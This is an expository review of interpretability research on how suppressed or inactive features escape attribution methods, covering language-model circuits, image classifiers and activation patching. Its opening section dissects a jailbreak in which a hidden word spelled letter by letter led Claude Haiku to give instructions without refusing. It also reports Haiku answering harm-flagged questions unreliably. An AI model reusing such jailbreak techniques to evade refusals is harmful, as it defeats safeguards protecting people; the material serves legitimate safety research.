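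The graph of the immediate refusal was easy to follow. Features for the dangerous object and features for making things together activated more specific features for making that object. These activated features for harmful requests, which promoted the first word of a refusal.

The graphs of the jailbreak explained part of what went differently. Haiku had assembled the hidden word from separate letter features, each of which contributed to the output on its own. No feature for the object itself took part, so Haiku represented nothing dangerous until it had written the word. After that, features for the object and for a request for instructions were active, yet Haiku still complied. The graphs of the next few words contained copying, grammar and instruction-following, but no strong path towards refusal. The researchers wrote that the graph "fails to tell us why a refusal circuit didn't activate",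 which was the central question.

They filled the gap by manually searching the activations at the crucial word for features related to harm or refusal. They found two plausible ones, which reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the openly worded request. A few others were active earlier in the text but were either less specific or extremely weak, with two at around 2%. The refusal mechanism was therefore nearly but not completely inactive, and most of its usual input was missing.

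Comparing these graphs with the graph of the immediate refusal suggested a reason. The features for the object and the features for a request were both active, but the features for *making this object* were not. They became active only after Haiku had restated the request in its reply. The researchers proposed that attention had failed to combine the two pieces of information.

To test this, the researchers activated one of the specific features at the crucial word, at 10 times its activation later in the reply. The features for harmful requests became active, and the probability of an immediate refusal rose to 85%. Steering more general features for the object, at a range of strengths, raised that probability from a negligible level to at most 6%, although it sometimes made Haiku refuse earlier than it otherwise would have.

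The contrast between specific and general features is good evidence for the hypothesis, because it rules out the idea that any strong signal about the object would restore the refusal. But the experiment only shows that the missing feature could restore the refusal at ten times its later strength. Its normal strength might not have been enough, and a later point in the same reply gives some reason to doubt that it was. After Haiku had restated the request, two of the specific features reached about 80% of their activation on the openly worded request, but the probability of a refusal was still only about 5%. The absence of the specific features may explain why Haiku did not refuse at the crucial word. It did not refuse soon afterwards because it was in the middle of a sentence and was more likely to continue it.

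The restored refusal also depended on how the researchers treated attention. It appeared when they let attention respond to the injected feature, but not when they froze attention, as it is in an attribution graph.

Another experiment on this reply shows how badly frozen attention can mislead. Haiku began its eventual refusal just after the end of a sentence, usually with "However", and the graph gave credit to features that mark a new sentence. The researchers set these features to zero and got opposite results depending on how they treated attention:

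- With attention frozen, Haiku refused more directly. The probability that it would begin with "I" rose to 81%.
- With attention free, Haiku did not refuse at all and continued with the instructions. The likeliest next word had a probability of 98%.

The refusal depended on the new-sentence features through a route that the graph does not contain. An analyst who ran only the frozen version would wrongly conclude that these features affect only the wording of the refusal.

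The result is also fragile, since changing one word of the puzzle made Haiku very likely to refuse soon after it restated the request. The case describes in detail one reply to one prompt, and other jailbreaks may work differently.

### A correct option that attention passed over

In the third case, every feature that the researchers identified as important was active, but attention was missing. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

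With two options, guessing would produce a score of about 48.1%. A model that reliably picked the wrong option to withhold the right one would score close to zero, so the harmful statement made the choice unreliable instead of reversing it.

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that Haiku no longer represented the correct option as correct. A feature that normally marks correct answers was weaker than before, but it was still stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases. The second was that Haiku selected the correct option as usual and a later layer reversed the choice. The attention heads that normally fetch the answer would then still have favoured the correct option, and often they did not. The remaining possibility was that something had interfered with the heads themselves.

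**How two features lower an attention score.** A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector, which it computes at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier position. The comparison gives a score. If the stream is $x_q$ at the current position and $x_k$ at an earlier one, the score is

$$s_k = x_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Now write each stream as a sum of features. The query side has features $i$ with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, and the key side has features $j$ with activations $b_j$ and directions $u_j$. The score becomes

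$$s_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{T}\,W_{QK}\,u_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each pair of features raises or lowers the score, depending on the sign of the bracket. The head then converts the scores at all positions into shares that add up to one, so a pair that lowers the score at one position moves attention to the others.

An invented example with two options shows how this can change an answer. A query feature for "about to answer" has activation 2. A key feature for "correct answer" has activation 1.5 on the correct option and 0.5 on the incorrect one, and the weight between the two features is +1. When the user states a harmful purpose, a refusal feature on the query side also activates at 2, and a harm feature activates at 1.2 on the correct option, with a weight of −1 between them.

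| | Score of correct option | Score of incorrect option | Attention to correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 3 − (2 × 1.2) = 0.6 | 1 | 40% |

The "correct answer" feature has the same activation in both rows, yet the head now attends more to the wrong option.

An attribution graph treats the 40% as a constant. The correct option contributes less to the output than it would have at 88%, but the graph has no arrow from the refusal feature to the attention share and doesn't show that the share was ever higher. The omission is worse than in the toy network, where zeroing the suppressor in the local replacement model would at least have switched R on. Here, zeroing the refusal feature would leave attention at 40%, because the local replacement model has frozen it.

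### Tracing the causes of attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to recover this missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into the products of feature pairs given above, which they call QK attributions, and rank the pairs by size. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each arrow of the graph to decide which heads to examine.

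That second calculation required a change to the graph. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow runs only from one layer to the next and cannot pass through a chain of heads. However, the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt that produced them.

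On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph had shown only that the letter B in the prompt led to B in the answer. QK attributions explained this link by showing that the important heads had high scores where a "correct answer" feature on the key side met a feature for answering multiple-choice questions on the query side. When the researchers steered the "correct answer" features down on B and up on another option, Haiku's answer changed.

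The method can also show why a head did *not* attend somewhere. Haiku says "Yes" when the user asks whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases the graph led back to similar features on the word "banana", so it did not explain the different answers. Different heads carried the signal in each case. Pairing banana with yellow raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered the scores of another, and pairing banana with red did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

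Goel and colleagues used the same approach on the harmful-purpose questions. A feature they call "refuse and redirect" stood out on the query side. In ordinary text, it responds when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. They compared its interactions with those of 1,000 random feature pairs in a typical answer-selecting head. Its interaction with a feature for harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, a strong reduction in attention, while its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The mechanism thus seems to steer attention away from harmful content, and therefore away from the correct answer, which contains that content.

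Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Changing only the query input of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the feature affects accuracy through attention, since the narrower intervention didn't change the feature's other routes to the output.

The key side of the account is less certain. If harm features on the correct option drove attention away, suppressing the one the researchers had identified should also have restored the right answers, but it did not do so consistently. Making the *incorrect* option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but it required steering at more layers and at earlier ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku spreads its assessment of harm over many features, so suppressing one is not enough. They also found that the error terms interact with the refusal feature.

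These findings are preliminary, and how the mechanism arose in training is unknown. Before assistant training, the underlying model scored 100% even with the harmful statements. A similar interaction appeared when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice, so the mechanism may extend beyond multiple-choice questions.

QK attributions solve only part of the problem. Each term is a product of two activations, so an inactive feature still contributes zero. The method can show a refusal feature that pushes attention away, because that feature is active. In the jailbreak, attention apparently failed to bring two pieces of information together. The cause may have been a positive interaction that was too weak or absent, and an absent term would not appear in the ranking.

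Choosing which heads to examine is also difficult, because a head's contribution to an arrow is proportional to how much it attended. A head that should have attended to the correct option but did not will have a contribution near zero. Goel and colleagues could find the right heads because earlier work had identified them on questions that Haiku answered normally.

Kamath and colleagues also note that their method explains the score at each position, but the final attention depends on competition among all positions. Negative contributions are available for every position, but the researchers had no automatic way to find the important ones and had to look through them by hand.

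### A head that suppresses matching items

Suppression of attention also occurs outside refusals. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for studying what a head does across a large body of text, and used it to examine several heads in Haiku. One of them avoids items that belong together and attends to the odd one out. For instance, in a list of countries followed by the word "Europe", it attended from "Europe" to Zambia.

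A test of this used 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in a certain country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's weights turn them into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The head therefore lowers the scores of the cities that match, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score without the head needing to detect that it is foreign.

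The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the passages that most activated the head had nothing to do with places, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what it does. Similarly, none of the passages that most activated one of the answer-selecting heads contained a multiple-choice question. Its general role seems to be copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant. If so, a refusal feature that interferes with this head could affect many kinds of reply.

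An analyst could easily miss such suppression. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the odd-one-out head attended strongly from "Ivory", in a mention of Ivory Coast, to an apparently unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. An analyst who saw only the version with the replacement would find one low attention value among many, with no sign that it resulted from suppression.

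## Experiments on toy networks and image classifiers

In the Haiku cases, nobody knew beforehand what had kept a feature inactive, so the researchers couldn't check their explanations against a known answer. Other researchers have studied suppression in networks where they built it in themselves, or where they could test for it by adding the suppressing concept to an input. Most of this work uses image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes.

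### Neurons that respond to an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence. A neuron $z_j$ encodes the absence of a concept $\hat{x}$ if adding that concept to the input $x$ lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j([x, C_{\hat{x}}=1]) < f_j([x, C_{\hat{x}}=0]),$$

where $C_{\hat{x}}$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. To behave this way, a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept. It also needs some positive input that keeps it active when the concept is missing, which can come from another concept or from a constant bias.

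The refusal feature R in the toy network fits this definition, with D supplying the positive input and S the negative connection. Circuit tracing misses S on prompts where S is active and R is inactive. Hesse and colleagues start from the opposite case, where the concept is absent and the neuron is active, and standard attribution fails there too. Suppose a classifier recognises an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of a Sussex spaniel. Attribution for the predicted class divides the credit among the picture's pixels, none of which shows the missing snout.

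They propose two remedies:

- *Non-target attribution* calculates the credit for one class on pictures of other classes. If a spaniel's snout counts against "setter", it should receive negative credit for the setter score on a picture of a spaniel.
- *Feature visualisation through minimisation* looks for inputs that push a neuron's preactivation as low as possible. The researcher either optimises an image for this purpose or picks the lowest-scoring patches from a dataset.

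The preactivation and the class score can both fall below zero because neither has passed through a threshold. In the toy network with D = 5 and S = 4, S gets a credit of 4 × (−2) = −8 for R's *preactivation*, although it got none for the refusal logit. Non-target attribution could therefore still miss a concept that acts only by silencing a unit deep inside the network.

Hesse and colleagues first tested the remedies on two tiny networks whose workings they could read from the weights. They built one by hand to copy a fruit fly motion detector, which responds to movement in one direction and is inhibited by movement in the other. Integrated gradients for the predicted class credited only the left-to-right movement that was present. Non-target attribution gave negative credit to right-to-left movement, which also appeared in the least activating patch.

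The other network learned from 20,000 small images, half of which had one green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. Its "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from a red-and-blue detector and a negative weight from a green detector. Standard attribution credited only the red and blue pixels, while non-target attribution identified the green one. The researchers also found an inhibition they had not planted, in which non-green pixels lowered the "green pixel" output even though those pixels carry no information about the class.

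### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

For a more realistic test, the researchers used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They examined every channel in the last layer before the classification step. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For each channel, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most, pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

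| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The ViT-B/16 figures are negative because the researchers used the lowest value across each image for that model instead of the average. Random patches show how much of the drop comes from pasting in any patch. An older method, which describes neurons by logical formulas that can include NOT, did no better than random patches. On VGG19, its patches gave 2.51, against 2.53 for random ones.

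The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. But the researchers had chosen each channel's patches because they gave that channel its lowest values. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the effect carries over to a new picture, and a channel could show a significant effect even if its inhibition served no purpose.

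A second experiment tested whether suppression changes what the classifier predicts. For each picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows a monkey is also positive evidence for "monkey". When the researchers prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the 84% therefore seems to come from new evidence for other classes. The effect of suppression alone is modest, though it might be larger if the patches targeted more than one channel.

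Hesse and colleagues think these absences help separate similar classes. In one of their three illustrations, patches of Border collies activated a channel and patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited it. They hand-picked three of eight patches for each illustration, and the full sets also included other concepts.

### A shortcut based on a missing patch

Encoded absences can also undermine attempts to correct a biased model. In a public collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to look for the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

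A common correction penalises the network during training whenever the patch receives credit for "benign", but the network can still learn that a *missing* patch means "malignant". The researchers therefore used non-target attribution to add a second penalty on the credit the patch receives for "malignant" in the same benign images. They tested the networks on images without patches and on images with the bias reversed, so that only malignant lesions had patches.

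| Training | Malignant lesions with a patch | Average, bias reversed | Average, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 17% | 41% | 77% |
| Both penalties | 43% | 59% | 81% |

A network trained on images without patches also scored 81% in the last test, and the researchers conclude that they removed the bias. The first column suggests that they removed only part of it, since the corrected network still misjudged more than half of the malignant lesions that had a patch. With a vision transformer, the second penalty raised average accuracy under the reversed bias only from 56% to 60%. Even so, a correction that considered only what was present left some of the shortcut in place.

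### How much negative credit proves

Hesse and colleagues warn that negative attributions alone do not guarantee an encoded absence. Attribution scores are noisy, and that reading also assumes that something neutral would fill the space if the concept were removed, whereas in a photograph something else always fills it.

They checked their results by adding the concept and measuring the output. Adding a patch next to a malignant lesion lowered the "malignant" score from −0.06 to −0.73, which confirms the inhibition. The average negative credit rose from 927 to 1,469, so 63% of the final amount was present without the patch. Similarly, on ImageNet, negative credit averaged 178 for images containing a channel's least activating patches and 112 for random images. A large negative total is therefore weak evidence without a comparison, and the drop in output after adding the concept is much stronger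 evidence.

Negative credit can also reflect a real effect that has nothing to do with the class. Suppose one input measures a signal plus background noise, and a second input measures only the noise. The best predictor subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets negative credit although it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Statisticians call the second input a suppressor variable, a different sense of "suppressor" from the one used here. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a two-input problem of this kind and finds that several attribution methods give such a variable non-zero importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would change the prediction, may typically include such variables too.

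### Images that excite and inhibit a feature at once

Two years earlier, *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) had questioned whether the most inhibiting inputs are the right ones to study. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so pushing an inactive feature further below zero doesn't change its output. Inhibition matters on inputs that would otherwise activate the feature.

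They therefore looked for maximally tense images, which both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature. They used gradient times activation to split the feature's preactivation into contributions from an earlier layer, and summed the positive and negative ones separately. They then selected the images with the largest contributions among those whose preactivation was just below zero. The feature is inactive on these images but would be active without the inhibition.

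Keeping the two sums separate also distinguishes the toy network's prompts A and B, which had identical attribution graphs. R receives +5 and −8 on prompt A but no input on prompt B, so the sums show that refusal was blocked on A and never promoted on B.

The researchers tried this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, focusing on a feature that detects curves. Some tense images contained a curve in the feature's preferred orientation and an opposing curve elsewhere. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, and the images were harder to interpret.

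They also tested whether people can understand inhibition. They showed 48 participants six images that excited a feature and asked them to pick, from nine others, the one that would excite it most and the one that would inhibit it most. Participants recognised exciting images well at every depth of the network. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the middle or late layers, where the pairing of exciting and inhibiting images looked arbitrary.

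This seems to conflict with the dog-breed result of Hesse and colleagues, which came from a late layer. Both results could hold, because a relationship may be obvious to someone who sees both sets of images but hard to guess from one set. But three illustrations with hand-picked patches cannot show that inhibition in late layers is usually meaningful.

A good deal of inhibition may also have no meaning. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and an unrelated feature can excite a detector by accident. Negative weights then cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that calculate the absolute values of six inputs. Each input contributed only to its own output when the network had 12 hidden units, but with fewer units, inputs also made positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, the same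 pattern that marks a tense image. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images tended to produce large contributions to many different features, as expected from interference. A large cancelled input may therefore indicate a suppressed feature, but it isn't enough to establish one.

### A suppressed output in a network with known features

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied what happens inside a network when training suppresses one of its outputs. Their autoencoder compresses 16 inputs into four hidden dimensions and reconstructs them, with a ReLU on each output. Each input is present 10% of the time. In the main experiment, two inputs, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the hidden space. After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, they trained it to keep B's output near zero while still reconstructing the other 15 inputs.

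They measured how well B's output detected B using AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. With the encoder fixed, the average AUROC after suppression was 0.505 across 100 such networks. In every network, B still raised the preactivation of its own output, but a lowered bias kept the total below zero. Restoring the bias alone to its earlier value brought the average AUROC back to 0.815. The recovery was only partial, as the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B, with false alarms on about 1% of the others.

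The researchers compared this with another repair, which replaces the ReLU with an absolute value so that a negative preactivation becomes a positive output. In an invented example of how the absolute value goes wrong, B adds 0.3 to the preactivation, A subtracts 0.3, and suppression has lowered the bias from 0 to −0.5.

| Input | Preactivation | Suppressed output | Absolute value | Bias restored |
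|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A only | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both repairs raise the output when B is present, but the absolute value raises it even more when B is absent. In the real networks, the absolute-value repair had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than chance, and ranked A above B in all 100 networks. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing B would have counted both repairs as successes. A claim to have recovered a feature therefore needs tests on inputs both with and without the concept.

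Published work does not always include the second. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 12 methods to make an image classifier forget a class, then boosted sparse-autoencoder features for that class using values from the original classifier. For some methods, the boost raised accuracy on pictures of birds from 0% to 100%. They conclude that most methods merely hide a class, but after the boost they report accuracy only on the forgotten class, so the classifier might have begun to label other pictures as birds too. The boost also raised accuracy to over 99% in a classifier retrained without any bird pictures. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from its earlier general training, but the inserted values came from a classifier that recognises birds and may themselves have supplied the information that the pictures showed birds.

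The hidden signal in the autoencoder survived partly because the researchers had fixed the encoder. When they trained the encoder at the same rate as the rest of the network, the length of B's vector in the hidden space fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not recover the signal (0.501). The vector shrank almost as much without the penalty on B's output, when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. When they also removed B from the inputs, its length stayed at 0.2. B disturbs the reconstruction of the other inputs without helping to predict them, so training reduces its influence.

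Even then, some information remained. A linear classifier reading the hidden state could barely detect B (0.511), but a more flexible one based on decision trees reached 0.722. Adding a little noise reduced the second classifier's score to chance. The signal behind a silent output can therefore be intact, faint, or possibly absent, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

### From known concepts to language models

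These experiments began with a known concept (a green pixel, a coloured patch or input B). Even with ImageNet, the researchers could search a list of 1,000 labels for rivals to a class. Language models have no comparable list of the features that might have been active, and a feature dictionary for a language model can contain millions of entries.

Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work, but suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts inhibit a predicted word. An analyst could calculate attributions for a refusal on prompts that the model answered. If a refusal feature is fully silenced, the analyst would have to calculate attributions for its preactivation, and so must already know which feature to examine. Searching for the text that drives a feature's value lowest can suggest unexpected suppressors, but the analyst must also choose the feature first.

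Adding a concept to text is also harder than adding one to a photograph, because an extra phrase can change the meaning of a whole prompt, while a patch in the corner leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Language model researchers often compare closely matched prompts instead.

Samanta and colleagues tested a small transformer, where raising the bias of a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.31% to 0.35%. But raising a token's bias increases its probability on any input, and they did not run the negative tests that could have shown whether the recovery was selective. They make no claim about large language models.

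The activation function also matters. The smooth functions in many language models, such as GELU and SiLU, let some signal through for inputs below zero. When Samanta and colleagues gave their autoencoder a GELU output, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output kept its information, as its AUROC hardly changed (0.853 before and 0.851 after).

Large models also use negative preactivations. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose preactivations departed most from a bell curve, and set only their negative preactivations to zero. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and Qwen3 8B became somewhat worse. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. An inactive feature is thus exactly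 zero because of the dictionary's threshold, and the neurons the dictionary replaces may still be contributing something. In an attribution graph, any such contribution has to appear under other features or in the error terms.

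## Contrastive prompt pairs

Ameisen and colleagues recommend running the model on a second prompt to find "counterfactually active" features, which are inactive on the prompt under study but would be active on a suitable alternative. In the Jordan and Batkin case, they compared prompts about known and unknown people and kept every feature that was active on at least one prompt of each pair. They expect this strategy to be "key to many circuit analyses going forward".

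Comparing two prompts narrows the search from the 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary to an average of at most 470 candidates per position. These include the "can't answer" features, because the Batkin prompt activates them. The comparison still misses any feature that neither prompt activates.

### What a second run adds

To find out which candidates matter, researchers use activation patching. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of patching a component $a$ as

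$$\text{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the refusal logit. The expression $\text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})$ means that the experimenter runs the model on $x_{\text{clean}}$ but forces $a$ to the value it has on $x_{\text{patch}}$.

In the toy network, D = 5 and S = 4 on the original prompt, so the refusal feature R is inactive and the network answers. Suppose that on a second prompt D is still 5 but S is 0. R is then 5, the refusal logit is 6, and the network refuses. Whether patching R on the original prompt has any effect depends on the replacement value:

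| Replacement for R | Value | Change in refusal logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Its value on another prompt where it is inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Its average over a dataset (say 0.5) | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Its value on the refusing prompt | 5 | +6 |

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that all three kinds of replacement are in use, and cites an argument that zeros and averages can push a model into states that no real input produces. Zero is the most common value for a sparse feature, but replacing a zero with a zero tests nothing. Replacing R's zero with its average gives R some credit, as it would any inactive feature that affects the logit and is sometimes active on other prompts. It doesn't show why R is inactive on this prompt.

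Patching the suppressor S, by contrast, makes the network recalculate R. Ablating every active feature in turn would reveal S without a second prompt, but wouldn't by itself show that S acts through R.

Path patching can separate the routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn it into a test of a hypothesis about which paths matter. The experimenter picks a reference input $x_r$ and a counterfactual input $x_c$, and divides the paths through the network into important and unimportant ones. Where several paths share a component, the method makes a separate copy of it for each, so that every path can have its own input. Important paths receive $x_r$ and the rest receive $x_c$. The average unexplained effect is

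$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big],$$

where $G$ is the original network, $G_H$ is the network with the mixed inputs, and $\delta$ measures how far apart their outputs are. A value of zero supports the claim that the remaining paths are unimportant, but only for the inputs tested.

With the refusing prompt as $x_c$, the path from S through R changes the refusal logit from 0 to 6. If both paths into R instead receive their values from prompt B in the earlier comparison, where D and S are both 0, R stays at 0 and the unexplained effect is zero, so the test accepts the hypothesis that neither path matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats paths as unimportant if they are close to zero on the data or roughly cancel as a set, and that either condition may fail on other data.

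### Scoring every feature at once

Patching features one at a time requires a separate run for each. Marks and colleagues instead estimate all the effects from gradients. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and treated both the features and the reconstruction errors as nodes. A sparse feature circuit consists of the nodes with the largest estimated effects and the strongest connections between them. The simplest estimate for a node is

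$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is gradient times activation, but with the difference between two activations in place of a single activation. This change gives R its full effect, 1.2 × (5 − 0) = 6.

This estimate is not enough for S, because the gradient for S on the original prompt is zero. An estimate that takes more compute applies integrated gradients between a node's values in the two runs.

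The next table shows both estimates for the refusal logit. The signs differ between columns because one column shows the effect of removing the suppression and the other the effect of adding it.

| | Start from the answering run, insert values from the refusing run | Start from the refusing run, insert values from the answering run |
|---|---|---|
| R: true effect | +6 | −6 |
| R: simple gradient | +6 | −6 |
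| S: true effect | +6 | −6 |
| S: simple gradient | 0 | −9.6 |
| S: integrated gradients | +6 | −6 |

The estimate of −9.6 is the slope on the refusing run, −2.4, multiplied by the change in S, which is 4. It is too large because R reaches zero when S is 2.5, and increasing S further has no effect. Integrated gradients accounts for this. Marks and colleagues approximate it with ten points, which would give +6.72 in one direction and −5.76 in the other, both much closer to the true effect than the simple gradient estimate.

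Integrated gradients also gave −6 earlier, with a hand-picked baseline. Here the second prompt supplies the baseline value for every feature. The analyst has to find a similar request that the model refuses, but doesn't need to know which feature made the difference.

Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But some of those nodes were error terms, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The simple gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the researchers used integrated gradients.

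For tasks without pairs, the method runs a single input and replaces each activation with zero. The difference for an inactive feature is then 0 − 0, so the method again misses the feature.

### Pairs that differ by "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) based their study on pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". They wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, making 648 pairs.

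Comparing negated prompts with their affirmative versions showed that six open models were processing the word "not", although their results on the negated prompts alone suggested they hardly understood it. They preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with more than 91% of the affirmative ones, but in over 95% of pairs "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in later layers, which outweighed the negation by promoting the affirmative answer regardless. When they prevented those layers from drawing on most earlier tokens, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 50.5% to 67.8%.

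They then asked how the models process "not amphibian". A model might suppress words related to amphibians, or it might construct a representation of the opposite and promote words such as "mammal". For every negated prompt, they listed the ten words that each of nine middle attention layers promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. Another language model searched these lists for relevant words and found evidence of construction for more than 80% of prompts and of suppression for more than 30%. Each prompt had up to 90 promoted and 90 suppressed words, so some matches could be accidental. But both kinds of evidence peaked at the layer where blocking attention did the most damage, which would be surprising if the matches were accidental.

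To find the features involved, Zhou and colleagues used a contrastive attribution score:

$$\text{score}(x) = C(x, P_-) - C(x, P_+).$$

$P_-$ is the negated prompt and $P_+$ is the affirmative one. $C(x, P)$ is component $x$'s direct contribution to the logit of the negated answer minus its direct contribution to the logit of the affirmative answer. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "frog", the affirmative answer, on the affirmative prompt and is inactive on the negated one. Its contribution is −2 on the affirmative prompt and 0 on the negated prompt, so its score is 0 − (−2) = +2, and its inactivity counts as helping the negated answer.

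The contrast therefore lets direct logit attribution credit an inactive feature, but not whatever suppressed it. In the toy network, R would score +6 in favour of answering, while S would still score 0 because it has no direct connection to the output. This limitation also affects the study's conclusion that construction plays the larger role, because the score and the word lists both measure direct effects on output words and could miss one feature suppressing another inside the model.

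The evidence from individual features is also limited. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features on each of roughly 20 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 13 features that promoted a suitable answer, across eight of the prompts. For example, one feature promoted "Windows" on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. On the other prompts, they could not interpret the features, or the autoencoder's reconstruction error was assigned all the attribution. Error terms, like features, can change between two prompts. If "not" suppressed something for which the autoencoder has no feature, the suppression will appear only as an unexplained change in the error.

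### Choosing the alternative

The second prompt determines what a comparison can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with an Italian translation locates the components that represent the language, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. A comparison misses anything that stays the same in both runs, even if the answer depends on it. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that make the model name a country.

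Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much this can matter in GPT-2 small. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that N-", with different numbers for N, which the model usually continues with another number. When they added noise to the input of attention head 5.6, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead gave the head its input from the same prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps to recognise that N is a number. If so, both results are correct, because the head matters for the choice between a number and something else, but not between one number and another.

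A very similar alternative prompt can leave the relevant feature inactive in both runs, while a very different one changes many features unrelated to the question. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with an invented person changes whether the model recognizes the name, but it also removes everything the model associates with Jordan, so the features for basketball will differ between the runs as reliably as those for being unable to answer.

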